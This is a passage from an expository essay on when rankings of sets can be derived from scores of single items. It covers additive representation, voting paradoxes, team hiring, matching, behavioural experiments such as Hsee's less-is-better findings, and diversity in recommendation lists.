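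If she also ranked bundles with any number of copies of each item, and strict independence held for those too, her ranking of ordinary sets would have to be a sum, so she couldn't keep both opinions. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, credits Vladimir Danilov and a researcher named Martin with a result of this kind. Allowing only a few copies isn't enough, since Slinko gives a ranking of bundles of at most two items, drawn from three kinds, that isn't a sum. It puts two of item 2 above a 1 and a 3, a single 1 above a 2 and a 3, and two of item 3 above a single 2. Across the three comparisons, each side contains one 1, two 2s and two 3s, so a sum would give both sides the same total.

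### Cancellation conditions

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the conditions missing from strict independence, called *cancellation conditions*. Each one forbids a group of strict comparisons in which every item appears as many times in the preferred sets as in the rejected sets. The same comparison may be counted more than once. If a ranking is complete, has no ties, and treats every item as worth having, it has an additive representation exactly when it satisfies strict independence and all the cancellation conditions.

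Slinko explains the conditions through bets. Under de Finetti's reading, with five possible states of the world, someone who thinks state 4 more likely than "1 or 3" should accept a bet that pays her one unit in state 4 and costs her one unit in state 1 or 3. The other three comparisons in the example give three more bets that she thinks favourable. But if she takes all four, her gains and losses cancel out in every state. Her judgements are therefore inconsistent, though this shows only when the four bets are considered together.

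For any given number of items, only finitely many conditions need checking, and Fishburn asked how large the groups of comparisons have to be. Strict independence and transitivity already exclude conflicts in groups of two or three, so those groups need no separate check. Fishburn proved that groups of four are enough for five items, and conjectured that groups of n − 1 are enough for n items.

Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, confirmed this for six items and refuted it for seven. They start from scores of 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11, with item 1 now the best. These scores produce seven basic ties, such as the one between items 2 and 3 and items 1 and 4, which both total 49. Conder and Slinko then break all seven ties so that each item appears as often in the preferred sets as in the rejected sets. No smaller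 group of comparisons in the resulting ranking cancels out in this way, so an analyst who checked every group of up to six would find nothing wrong, even though no scores fit the ranking.

An upper bound from Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg implies that groups of eight comparisons are always enough for seven items. Slinko's survey lists whether groups of seven are enough as an open problem. It also reports that, for every n from 7 to 13, Conder found rankings of n items that need groups of at least n comparisons.

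### How common the failures are

The table shows how many complete, tie-free rankings of sets satisfy strict independence, given one fixed ranking of the items, all of them worth having. The first two rows come from Christian and colleagues. The last two come from Conder and Slinko, who used a computer and corrected Fishburn's earlier total of 561 for five items.

| Items | Rankings with strict independence | Sums of scores | Not sums |
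|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 546 | 516 | 30 |
| 6 | 169,444 | 124,187 | 45,257 |

The share of rankings that can't be reproduced by adding up values assigned to the items rises from about 5 per cent with five items to about 27 per cent with six. These percentages aren't estimates of how many people have such preferences, because nothing suggests that people are equally likely to hold each possible ranking.

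Most of the failures are also mild, in that some scores never put two sets in the wrong order and go wrong only by making some sets equal. Such scores exist for all 30 exceptions with five items and for 40,055 of those with six. An executor who used them would sometimes think the heir indifferent when she had a preference, but would never give her the worse of two shares thinking it the better. For the other 5,202 exceptions with six items, any scores that give at least one item a positive value and none a negative one put at least one pair of sets in the wrong order. In terms of bets, a person with such a ranking would accept a collection of bets that loses money whatever happens.

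All the rankings in the table satisfy strict independence. The shopper who wants one left shoe and one right shoe violates it with only three items.

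## When the value of an item depends on the rest of the set

An item's *marginal contribution* to a set is the change in the set's value when the item is added. If v(S) is the value of the set S, item x contributes v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S). If a set's value is the sum of its items' individual values, an item contributes the same amount to every set it is added to.

Suppose a shopper values a hat at 8, a left or right shoe by itself at 1, and the pair of shoes at 20. The left shoe adds 1 to an empty bag and 19 to a bag that holds the right shoe. Two items are *complements* if each adds more value when the other is present, and *substitutes* if each adds less. A second hat, for example, might be a substitute for the first, worth 7 by itself but adding only 1 to a bag that already holds the first hat.

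Values show *diminishing returns* if no item contributes more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, whenever B contains A and x is in neither,

v(B ∪ {x}) − v(B) ≤ v(A ∪ {x}) − v(A).

Mathematicians call such values *submodular*, and *supermodular* if the inequality always runs the other way.

The shopper wants the hat if she may take one thing, but both shoes if she may take two, because the pair is worth 20 and a hat with one shoe is worth 9. No item ranking gives both answers under a responsive rule. To give her the hat in the first case, the ranking must put the hat above the right shoe. A responsive rule then counts replacing the right shoe with the hat as an improvement, so it ranks the left shoe and the hat above the pair of shoes. Scoring the items doesn't help, because a rule that adds up scores is also responsive.

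Substitutes cause the same trouble. If a scarf always adds 5, the shopper prefers the second hat alone to the scarf alone, but prefers the first hat with the scarf (13) to the two hats together (9). Each item improves any set it joins, so her preferences are separable, but they are not responsive. The textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* gives a similar example, in which adding an ingredient always makes someone like a dessert more. She prefers milk to chocolate syrup when there is no ice cream, and syrup to milk when there is.

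A ranking of sets doesn't always show whether items are complements. The ranking {x, y}, {x}, {y}, ∅, from best to worst, fits the values 10, 2, 1, 0, which make x and y complements, and also 2.5, 2, 1, 0, which make them substitutes. To tell the two cases apart, we need to measure how much the person values each set, such as by how much money they would pay for it. Diminishing returns can also leave the ranking unchanged. If a set's value is the square root of its items' total score, each item adds less to a larger set, but adding up the scores still ranks the sets correctly.

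### Organic unities

The philosopher G. E. Moore's *principle of organic unities*, from *Principia Ethica* (1903), holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Moore was writing about intrinsic value, the value a thing would have if it existed alone, and not about what people prefer. His main example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that a beautiful object nobody perceives has little value, as does mere awareness, but that the two together have a great deal. He also allowed that wickedness and pain, both evils, might be less bad together than the wickedness alone if the pain is a punishment.

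Moore holds that the parts keep their own values inside the whole, and that the whole has some further value. Others, including Jonathan Dancy, reply that the parts change in value when the context changes. In the shoe example, Moore would say that each shoe is still worth 1 and the pair adds 18, while his opponents might say that each shoe is worth 10 beside the other.

Both accounts give the pair a value of 20, and either can represent any list of set values, because the difference in value between the whole and its parts can be assigned to the whole or divided among the parts. So even a complete ranking of sets cannot settle the dispute.

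Judging a part within its whole might settle whether the part's own value has changed or only the value of the whole. Someone who approves of the punishment still has a reason to regret the wrongdoer's pain if the pain stays bad and only the whole improves, but not if the pain has become good. People's intuitions about regret differ, though, and some of the regret may be about the crime that made the punishment necessary.

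The rival view also needs a way to assign each part a value in context. Marginal contributions don't work, because each shoe adds 19 when it joins the other, and the total of 38 is nearly twice the value of the pair. The view also doesn't make it easier to rank sets from information about items. With ten items, each could join 512 different sets of the others, so a full account needs 5,120 values for items in context, while valuing every non-empty set directly takes 1,023.

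### A winning combination that nobody chose

When a ballot has several yes-or-no questions, officials normally count each question separately. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that the winning combination of answers can be the one that the fewest people voted for. Suppose three voters answer YYN, YNY and NYY. Yes wins each question by two votes to one, so the winning combination is YYY, which nobody voted for.

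The result can look worse with more questions. In a manuscript on the same paradox, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker give an example with eleven voters and four proposals. Three voters say no to all four. The other eight each say yes to three proposals and no to one, with two of the eight opposing each proposal. All four proposals pass by six votes to five, even though nobody voted for all four and the most common ballot rejected them all.

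Brams and colleagues also examined the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, who faced 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. Nobody voted for the combination that won in the county, which is unsurprising because 28 questions allow 268 million combinations of yes and no. The result for three environmental bond issues is more informative. The winning combination was yes, no, yes. Fewer than 6 per cent of voters chose it, while 26 per cent voted for all three bonds and 25 per cent voted against all three.

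Whether such a result is bad depends on how voters rank the combinations they didn't vote for, which the ballots don't show. Brams and colleagues prove that the usual count is equivalent to a scoring rule for combinations. For each ballot, a combination gains one point for every question on which the two agree and loses one point for every question on which they differ. The combination with the most points wins. In the three-voter example, YYY gets 3 points and each combination that someone voted for gets 1. The count therefore works like an extension rule that treats all questions as equally important and unconnected.

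If the three voters do see the questions that way, passing everything is a good compromise, since each voter gets her way on two questions out of three. But suppose each voter gains 1 from each proposal she supports and loses 3 from the one she opposes. Passing everything then leaves every voter worse off by 1 than passing nothing. The voters' preferences are additive in both cases, and the ballots are the same because they don't record how strongly each voter feels about each proposal.

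Equal importance doesn't guarantee a good result either. In a paradox named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, most voters can disagree with the result on most questions. If five voters answer YNN, NYN, NNY, YYY and YYY, every proposal passes by three votes to two, but the first three voters each disagree with two of the three results. If each question matters equally to them, those three would vote to reject all the proposals rather than accept them all. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) uses a similar example with independent questions.

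According to *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, if voters have separable preferences and some combination would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, voting question by question selects it. No such combination exists for Anscombe's five voters or for the three voters with strong dislikes.

### Ballots that cannot express links

A different failure occurs when a voter's answer to one question depends on the result of another. Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, describe five residents who vote on whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

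- Two residents: pool only, court only, neither, both.
- Two residents: court only, pool only, neither, both.
- One resident: both, pool only, court only, neither.

If everyone votes for her favourite outcome, each proposal passes by three votes to two. The town builds both, which is the last choice of four of the five residents. The fifth resident did vote for both. The problem is that the other four had no way to write "yes, unless the other one passes".

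The example assumes that residents vote for their favourite outcome. Lang and Xia call this assumption arbitrary, though they mention experiments that support it. A resident whose favourite outcome is the pool alone should vote against the pool if she expects the court to pass. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, point out that her calculation is harder than this, because her vote on the pool matters only when the other votes on it are evenly split. She therefore has to estimate the court's chances of passing in that case.

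Lacy and Niou (2000) show in *A Problem with Referendums* that when some voters' preferences on one question depend on the outcome of another, majority voting may select an outcome that would lose to every other outcome head to head, or even one that every voter ranks last. They report a real example of such a paradox from a vote on the internet. They also find that holding the votes one after another, or letting voters trade votes, prevents both results. Lacy and Niou conclude that legislatures, where both remedies are easier, deal with linked questions better than referendums do.

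Suppose the town votes on the pool first and announces the result. The pool passes, and then everyone except the fifth resident votes against the court, so the town builds only the pool. If it votes on the court first, it builds only the court. Either result is the first or second choice of at least four residents, but whoever sets the order decides which one the town gets.

Voting in sequence gives less protection when there are more questions. Lang and Xia construct an example with three proposals where all three pass, even though every voter would prefer any of the four outcomes in which the first one fails. When the voters decide on the first proposal, they don't yet know what will happen to the other two.

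It is unclear how often voters link questions. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible outcomes, which a voter can rank in 40,320 ways without ties, and only 384 of these are separable. Lang and Xia cite this rarity as a reason to think that real voters seldom have separable rankings, but people don't pick rankings at random. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) cites earlier research in which voters' preferences were separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and welfare for families with children. A minority of voters who link the questions could still swing a close vote.

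### Choosing a team from individual scores

Employers usually assess candidates one at a time, although the people they hire will work together. In *Team Performance with Test Scores*, Kleinberg and Raghu (2015) ask when an employer can give each candidate a score, hire the k highest scorers and be sure of a team close to the best available. The score may use any information about the candidate, but it can't depend on who else applies.

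If a team's output is the sum of its members' outputs, the employer can get the best team by choosing the candidates with the highest average output.

Suppose that team members work independently and only the best result counts, as when several designers enter a contest for the same firm. Some candidates always produce work worth 1.01. Others produce work worth 1,000 one time in a thousand and otherwise nothing, so their average is 1. An employer who hires ten people by their averages gets ten steady workers and a best result of 1.01. Ten of the erratic candidates would give an expected best result of about 9.96. In general, the optimal team of k people can have an expected best result nearly k times that of a team hired by averages, but never more than k times.

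Kleinberg and Raghu propose scoring candidates by their potential, the expected best result of k independent attempts by the candidate, where k is the size of the team. A steady worker's potential is 1.01 and an erratic one's is about 9.96, so the employer hires the erratic workers. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that the best team's expected result is less than 30 times that of the team chosen this way, however large the team is. If the team's h best results count, the score uses k/h attempts. When every member's result counts, k/h is 1, and the score is again the candidate's average result.

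The factor of 30 is a worst-case guarantee, and the typical loss may be far smaller. But for a team of ten, plain averages have a guarantee of a factor of 10, so the proof gives an employer a reason to switch to potential only if the team has about 30 members or more. Kleinberg and Raghu also analyse a second score, the average of the best 1/k of a candidate's results, and put its factor at about 16.

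No score can guarantee a factor below 9/8. To see why, suppose the employer needs two people. Ann produces 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, Bea always produces 1, and Cal produces 4/3 half the time and nothing otherwise. Ann belongs on the team, so the choice is whether to score Bea or Cal higher.

- If Cal scores higher, the employer hires Ann and Cal, whose expected best result is 4/3. Ann and Bea would have given 3/2, which is 9/8 as much.
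- If Bea scores higher, replace Ann with someone exactly like Bea. The employer then hires the two Beas, whose best result is always 1. Bea and Cal would have given 7/6.

Bea is the better partner for Ann, and Cal is the better partner for Bea. A score fixed in advance can't reflect both facts.

The guarantee for potential also requires the members' results to be independent, and it doesn't hold for every kind of team with diminishing returns. For example, Kleinberg and Raghu prove that no score can guarantee any fixed factor for teams of all sizes when a team's performance is the number of different subjects its members know between them.

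In a simplified version of their argument, a team of ten is chosen from eleven groups of eleven candidates. Each group has its own eleven subjects, and each member knows all but one of them, with each member missing a different subject. Ten people from one group know 11 subjects between them, while ten people from ten different groups know 100.

Take any way of scoring applicants, and consider the group whose second-lowest score is highest. Its top ten members each score at least as high as the lowest scorer in every other group. If the only applicants are these ten people and the lowest scorer from each of the other ten groups, the employer hires the ten from this group if ties go against her. She gets 11 subjects when she could have had 100, and the gap widens as the team grows.

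Individual scores can be useless for choosing a set whose items are complements. Suppose a team's performance is the number of pairs of members who work well together. By a similar argument, for every method of scoring applicants individually, there is some pool in which the ten highest scorers include no such pair, although ten other applicants all work well together and would have formed 45 pairs.

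When returns diminish, an employer who can assess partial teams can do better by hiring one person at a time, each time choosing the candidate who adds most to those already hired. Kleinberg and Raghu cite a classic result that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible performance, as long as adding a member never makes a team worse. In the example with eleven groups, it finds the team that knows 100 subjects, because the first person hired from each group adds ten subjects and the second adds only one.

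### Matching when firms want combinations

When many firms or colleges recruit from the same applicants, each one's choices limit whom the others can recruit. A matching is *stable* if nobody would rather leave their arrangement, and no firm and group of workers would all prefer to be matched with each other instead. Barberà and colleagues note that conclusions about matching depend heavily on assumptions about preferences over sets of partners.

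If firms have responsive preferences, a stable matching always exists, and a procedure called *deferred acceptance* finds one. Each worker applies to her favourite firm. Each firm provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply. The procedure works because later applicants never make a firm want back a worker it has rejected.

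In 1982 Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford showed that stable matchings also exist under a weaker condition, which allows substitutes but excludes complements. Under this condition, a firm that wants a worker from some pool of applicants still wants her if other applicants drop out.

Complements can leave no stable matching at all. Suppose a firm called Duo wants workers a and b together but would rather have nobody than just one of them. A firm called Solo has one place and prefers a to b, and b to nobody. Worker a prefers Duo, worker b prefers Solo, and both would rather have either job than none. Every acceptable arrangement breaks down:

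- If Duo hires both, b leaves for Solo.
- If Solo hires a, Duo offers jobs to both workers, and both accept.
- If Solo hires b, it replaces b with a, who has no job.
- If nobody has a job, Solo hires one of the workers.

Deferred acceptance fails here because Duo comes to regret rejecting worker a. She applies to Duo, which rejects her because b hasn't applied. She then goes to Solo, which takes her and rejects b. When b applies to Duo, Duo wants both workers, but it has already rejected a.

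A clearing house that accepts only rankings of individual workers would not detect the problem. If Duo reports that it has two places and prefers a to b, the procedure assigns a to Duo and b to Solo. That matching would be stable if Duo's preferences were responsive, but Duo gets a alone, which it considers worse than hiring nobody.

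## How people judge items and sets differently

When a clearing house misjudges what Duo thinks of a pair of workers, Duo's own view is plainly the one to respect. It is less clear which view to respect with people, because their judgements of sets can change with how they are asked. When a person's view of a set conflicts with her views of its members, either could misstate what she wants.

### Paying less for more

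Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students how much they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 intact pieces: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven broken. A buyer of the larger set could throw away the broken pieces and still have seven more intact ones than in the smaller set.

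Students who saw only one of the sets offered $32.69 on average for the smaller set and $23.25 for the larger. Students who saw both offered $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, call the first way of judging "separate evaluation" and the second "joint evaluation".

Hsee argues that people who see a single option go by whatever is easy to judge. Students can easily tell that broken saucers are bad, but few know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot for the money. When they see the sets side by side, they can easily judge the difference in number too.

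Hsee found the same reversal with ice cream. In a study of 69 students, those who saw one serving offered $2.26 for seven ounces heaped above the rim of a small cup, but $1.66 for eight ounces in a large cup that wasn't full. Those who saw both servings offered more for the eight ounces. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023) repeated Hsee's work and described the replication as mostly successful.

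Hsee's students were not spending their own money. In *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind* (2002), the economist John List looked for the effect in a real market, the sports card trade. Alevy, List and Adamowicz ran a second version at a card show in Orlando, Florida, and reported it in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?* (2010). They auctioned ten baseball cards with a book value of about $15, and the same ten plus three cards in poor condition, with a total book value of about $18. Winners paid a randomly drawn lower bid, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the cards were worth to them. The table shows the average bids.

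| Bidders | Ten cards, seen alone | Thirteen cards, seen alone | Ten cards, side by side | Thirteen cards, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-dealers | $4.05 | $1.82 | $2.89 | $3.32 |
| Dealers | $3.52 | $3.36 | $3.21 | $3.48 |

Non-dealers who saw only one bundle bid less than half as much for thirteen cards as for ten. The gap among dealers was small enough to be due to chance. When another 15 dealers could buy either bundle for $3, all chose the thirteen cards.

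Part of the non-dealers' discount may have been sensible. A bidder who sees three bad cards might suspect that the other ten are worse than they look. In List's original auction, where bidders could see an independent grader's verdict on the cards, non-dealers who saw one bundle bid $4.85 for the ten and $3.06 for the thirteen, a smaller gap. But suspicion doesn't explain the whole effect. As Alevy and colleagues point out, bidders who saw the graded bundles side by side had the same information about quality as those who saw only the thirteen cards, yet they bid more for the thirteen.

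The same researchers found a weaker effect with public goods. They asked people at the University of Maryland whether they would pay a fixed sum, $50 or $100, towards cleaning up 500 acres of wetland or preserving 500 acres of farmland. A larger version of each programme added 50 acres with only partial or temporary protection. Of the people who saw one version, 62 per cent would pay for the smaller programme and 58 per cent for the larger, which is not a reliable difference. Of those who saw both, 26 per cent chose the smaller, 49 per cent the larger and 25 per cent neither. So about a third of those willing to pay chose the smaller programme even when they could see that the larger one cost the same.

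### Averaging and adding

Adding an item of positive but below-average value to a set raises the set's total value and lowers its average. People who judge a set by its total value therefore satisfy monotonicity but violate dominance, and people who judge it by its average value do the reverse.

People's prices look like averages when they evaluate sets separately and like sums when they evaluate them jointly, but neither rule fits very well. If an intact piece of dinnerware counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, the average falls from 1 to 0.775. That would reduce the offer of $32.69 to about $25, not far from the actual $23.25. But the three poor cards reduced the average book value only from $1.50 to about $1.38 a card, while non-dealers' bids fell by more than half. Ice cream has no better and worse parts to average. Hsee's account, in which people use an easily judged feature as a stand-in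 for value, covers all three cases.

Adding up the values of the pieces also predicts the dinnerware offers poorly. The larger set has 29 per cent more intact pieces, yet students who saw both sets offered only 8 per cent more for it. They may have thought that six intact cups were of little use with only one intact saucer.

Hsee also warns against treating the separate prices as evidence that anyone preferred the smaller set. Each student in that condition priced one set without knowing the other existed. The group averages violate monotonicity, but only the students who saw both sets ranked them. Most of the evidence from those students suggests that they preferred the larger set.

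### Sets of possible prizes

Dominance makes more sense when the person will get only one member of the set, and people do follow it in that case. Vrijdags (2013), in *Min- and Max-induced rankings*, tested the main conditions on set rankings with money prizes in two online experiments. The experiments had 101 and 131 participants, most of them psychology students at Ghent University. Each set stood for a lottery, a container of a hundred tickets. For example, {28, 17} meant that some tickets paid €28 and the rest €17, in unknown numbers. Vrijdags told participants that ten of them would play one of their chosen lotteries for real money. Everyone made each choice twice, which let her estimate how often people clicked on the set they did not prefer.

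Vrijdags estimates that 97 per cent of participants preferred {28, 17} to {28, 17, 13} and also {37, 28, 17} to {28, 17}, as dominance requires. Violations of independence were much more common. In each row of the table, she added the same prize to both sets, and the last column gives her estimate of how many participants truly reversed their preference.

| Preference at first | Prize added to both | Preference afterwards | Share who reversed |
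|---|---|---|---|
| {20} over {20, 18} | 1 | {20, 18, 1} over {20, 1} | 98% |
| {100} over {95, 90} | 10 | {95, 90, 10} over {100, 10} | 94% |
| {4, 3} over {3} | 35 | {35, 3} over {35, 4, 3} | 52% |

These percentages don't measure how often independence fails in ordinary life, because Vrijdags chose prizes that would tempt people to break each condition and, of several tests, reports the one with the most violations. This makes the result for dominance more impressive, since almost nobody broke it even in its hardest test.

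The reversals are also as easy to defend as those of the tenant who ranks lists of flats by their average, since the added prize changes the average of the smaller set more. Most of these participants satisfied dominance but violated independence, the two conditions that Kannai and Peleg showed to conflict.

Rules that compare sets first by their best or worst member predicted people's choices poorly. Vrijdags offered participants three choices that together distinguish these rules from averaging, which treats each prize as equally likely. An estimated 82 per cent chose as averaging predicts, preferring {6, 5} to {7, 1}, {25, 20} to {21}, and {28, 27, 2} to {29, 3}. Only 4 per cent chose as the worst-member rules predict, and 2 per cent as the best-member rules predict. In the last pair, most people preferred the set whose best and worst prizes were both lower, because two of its three prizes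 were good.

Averaging does not explain every choice either. About 46 per cent of participants preferred {35, 4, 3} to {35, 3}, though the first set averages 14 and the second 19. Vrijdags suggests that some people like having more possible outcomes between the best and the worst. Participants' beliefs about the tickets could also explain this preference. Someone who expects half the tickets in either container to pay €35 should choose the first, because its €4 tickets then replace some of the €3 tickets and none of the €35 ones.

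Vrijdags and Marchant followed this up with 193 participants in *From Uniform Expected Utility to Uniform Rank-Dependent Utility* (2015). If people judge sets by their average, they should never prefer the combination of two sets with no prize in common to both of the original sets. But when the sets were {30, 23} and {27, 25}, an estimated 73 per cent preferred {30, 27, 25, 23} to each of them. Only 21 per cent ranked the three sets in a way consistent with averaging.

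Averaging did better in a second test, with {70, 60, 20} and {55, 50, 45}, where 54 per cent complied with it. Both tests are demanding because the sets have equal or nearly equal averages. In the first test the averages are 26.5 and 26, and the combined set averages 26.25. A slight preference for more outcomes is enough to decide such a choice, so the failures show that averaging doesn't fully explain people's judgements, but not that it predicts them poorly when the averages are far apart.

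### Choosing several things at once

People's choices of single items and of sets also differ when they put the set together themselves. In 1990 Itamar Simonson reported that students picked a wider variety of snacks for several class meetings when they chose them all at once, in advance, than when they chose one at each meeting. Daniel Read and George Loewenstein found the same pattern in 1995 and named it *diversification bias*.

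Whether choosing variety is a mistake depends on when the chooser expects to eat the snacks. Suppose three snacks are worth 10, 8 and 6 to a student. A second helping of the same snack on the same day is worth half as much as the first, and a third is worth a quarter as much. If she eats all three snacks in one afternoon, one of each is worth 24 and three of her favourite are worth 17.5. If a week passes between snacks and her appetite recovers, three of her favourite are worth 30. A student who picks one of each for three separate weeks may be choosing as if she will eat them all in one afternoon.

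She may instead be unsure what she will like in two weeks. Variety then protects her from being stuck with three snacks she no longer likes. It doesn't raise her expected enjoyment if one snack remains the best choice for every week, but a cautious person might accept slightly less enjoyment on average to lower the risk of disliking all three.

In one of Read and Loewenstein's studies, trick-or-treating children chose two chocolate bars at one house, or one bar at each of two neighbouring houses. The children who chose both bars together were more likely to take two different kinds. Timing is a weak explanation for this difference, because both bars end up in the same bag within minutes. The choices alone don't show which group got what it wanted. The children who chose one bar at a time may have wanted a mixed bag but neglected what they already had, or those who chose both together may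 have wanted two of their favourite but given variety too much weight.

### Scoring courses and choosing schedules

Most of these experiments ask people to judge sets but not to report on the members. *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2022) compared the two kinds of report directly. The subjects were students at the Wharton School, a business school that was considering a new way to allocate places on courses. The proposed mechanism gives students roughly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for course prices at which each student can get the best schedule she can afford, with little or no overbooking. To find that schedule, a computer has to rank sets of courses on her behalf.

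Students reported a score for each course and could add adjustments for pairs. A schedule's value was the sum of its course scores and any adjustments for pairs it contained. If a student gives finance 60, marketing 50 and negotiation 45, and enters an adjustment of −40 for taking marketing and negotiation together, finance with marketing is worth 110 and marketing with negotiation is worth 55.

Adjustments let students report complements and substitutes, but only between pairs of courses. Suppose a student could manage any two of three demanding courses but not all three. A penalty on each pair would also lower the scores of schedules with only two of the courses, even though she doesn't mind those schedules.

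Budish and Kessler then had the students choose between whole schedules and used those choices to check the reports. They found that reporting mistakes meaningfully harmed the mechanism's performance. Students had more trouble giving the right numbers than putting courses in the right order.

That pattern matters because some comparisons between sets depend on the items' scores, not just their order. Suppose a student gives four courses scores of 60, 50, 45 and 30. The first and last together are worth 90, and the middle two 95. If the student wrote 60 for the first course when 70 would be more accurate, the four courses are still in the right order, but the comparison between the pairs is backwards. A ranking of the items alone can't settle this kind of comparison, between an outer pair and an inner pair.

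The reports were still good enough to be useful. Students were happier on average with the new mechanism than with the points auction it was to replace, and fewer of them envied another student's schedule. The experiment helped persuade Wharton to adopt the mechanism, and researchers have since built machine-learning tools to correct reports of this kind. But the improvement was an average one over a flawed auction, so a particular student could still get a schedule she would not have chosen.

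### Which judgement to trust

The baseball cards are the best argument for using judgements of items to correct judgements of sets. Someone who wants ten cards has no reason to want them less when three more are added, because the cards don't interfere with one another and she can throw away any she dislikes. The discount on the larger bundle shrinks when bidders have more information or experience, and it disappears when they see both bundles, as one would expect of a mistake. A bidder would do better to add up what each card is worth to her than to rely on her first reaction to the whole lot.

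However, people in the studies by Hsee and by Alevy and colleagues changed their view when they saw a second set. The less-is-more findings are therefore good evidence against judging a set in isolation, but they give little support to deriving its value from item scores, because the experimenters never collected any.

Hsee doesn't think joint evaluation is always the better guide either. He imagines a novelist who has written two versions of a book and asks a critic to read both. The critic may recommend one version even though readers, who will see only one, would enjoy the other more. Alevy and colleagues make a similar point about public policy, since people live with the programme their government chose and not with the alternative. This argument is strong for a novel or a meal, where the impression is much of what the person gets. It is weaker for dinnerware, because a buyer who dislikes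 the broken saucers can throw them away.

The opposing view is that a person's report on a single item only partly describes what they want. To score a course, a student has to imagine the rest of her term, and she may imagine a different term for each course. When she looks at a whole schedule, she can see the early mornings, the overlapping deadlines and the two courses that cover the same material. Philosophers who debate organic unities disagree about whether such effects belong to the parts or to the whole, but a list of separate scores leaves them out either way.

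Vrijdags's lotteries support this view. Everyone agrees that €20 is better than €18, but that ranking did not determine how people ranked the sets. A system that changed their choices to satisfy independence would give them {20, 1} when nearly all of them wanted {20, 18, 1}. The item ranking left out the odds and the size of the gaps between prizes, not any interaction between them.

The course experiment gives the second view only partial support. If a student's choice of schedule contradicts her scores, the scores may have left out a real clash between courses. But she may also have scored a course inaccurately, which more careful questions could fix, or the choice itself may be the mistake. Comparing two full schedules is hard, and a student who fixes on one unpleasant seminar may undervalue the whole schedule because of it, as Hsee's students did with the dinnerware set that included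 broken saucers.

Neither kind of judgement should always take priority. An item-based answer deserves more weight when the items don't affect one another and the person can discard what she doesn't want, but her own comparison of the sets should prevail when she can say what her reports about the items left out. Many real disagreements won't fit either case, and an experiment that follows the same people from one kind of judgement to the other would help with those.

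In such an experiment, each participant would value single items, then judge sets of them both alone and side by side. The researcher would repeat every question to separate slips from settled views. Some of the goods should have no obvious interaction, like the cards, and others should be like courses or clothes. Where a participant's answers conflict, the researcher would show her the conflict, give her the reasons on each side, and ask which answer she wants to change. If set judgements are errors, she should usually change her judgement of the set, even for clothes and courses. If item judgements are incomplete, she should keep her view of the set and be able to name something the item values left out.

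Her revised answer might only reflect which argument sounded better, so the researcher would also need to find out how satisfied people are with the set they receive. The researcher could randomly give participants with conflicting answers either the set that their item values favour or the one they chose directly, and ask them to rate it some weeks later. Half of them should rate it without being reminded of the other set. If everyone were reminded, the follow-up would be a joint evaluation and would favour whichever set looks better in a comparison.

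## Automated selection from scores for single items

Recommendation services seldom ask users to judge whole lists. A common design predicts a score for each item, such as the chance that a user will click on it, and shows the k items with the highest scores. If the items have different costs or have to fit together, the system looks for the permitted set with the largest total score.

Both versions rank sets by adding up their members' scores. As with the heir's shares, picking the best k items requires only the order of the scores, but picking items under a budget also requires the gaps between them. Either way, the rule assumes that an item adds the same amount to every set.

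Suppose 60 per cent of a news site's users want articles on topic A and 40 per cent want topic B. The site can't tell which users are which, and each user is content with one relevant article. If an article's score is the share of users who want it, every A article scores 0.6 and every B article scores 0.4. The two highest-scoring articles are both about A, and they serve 60 per cent of users. A pair with one article on each topic would serve everyone, but its total score is 1.0, against 1.2 for the two A articles.

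The scores are accurate. A total of 1.2 is the average number of relevant articles per user, which is the right measure if everyone wants to read two articles. For users who want only one, the list is a menu, and Kreps's formula, with users in place of moods, values the two lists at 0.6 and 1. Better predictions for single articles wouldn't fix the mistake, because it comes from adding the scores.

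### Lists that avoid repetition

Designers have several ways to make a list more varied. In 1998 Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed *maximal marginal relevance*, which builds the list one item at a time. Each new item has the highest value of

λ × score − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already on the list,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Let λ be 0.8, and let A and B articles have a similarity of 0. After one A article, a B article is worth 0.32. A second A article is worth 0.30 if its similarity to the first is 0.9, so the list gets one of each. If the similarity is 0.7, the second A article is worth 0.34 and the list gets two about A.

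A *determinantal point process* gives each possible list a probability that rises with the quality of its items and falls with their similarity. For two items with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the probability is proportional to q₁²q₂²(1 − s²). If the scores are used as qualities, the mixed list is more probable than the list of two A articles only if the similarity between the A articles is above about 0.75.

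Both methods can find the list that serves everyone, but only if the designer picks suitable numbers. Neither the similarity of two articles nor the value of λ shows whether a user is content with one article. A user who wants to read everything about last night's match would be better off with two A articles, however similar they are.

A third approach is to score the whole list with a function, usually one with diminishing returns, and search for a list that scores high. In the example, the function could be the share of users who find at least one relevant article. The function makes the assumption about users explicit, but the designer has to know that the assumption is true and how many users want each topic.

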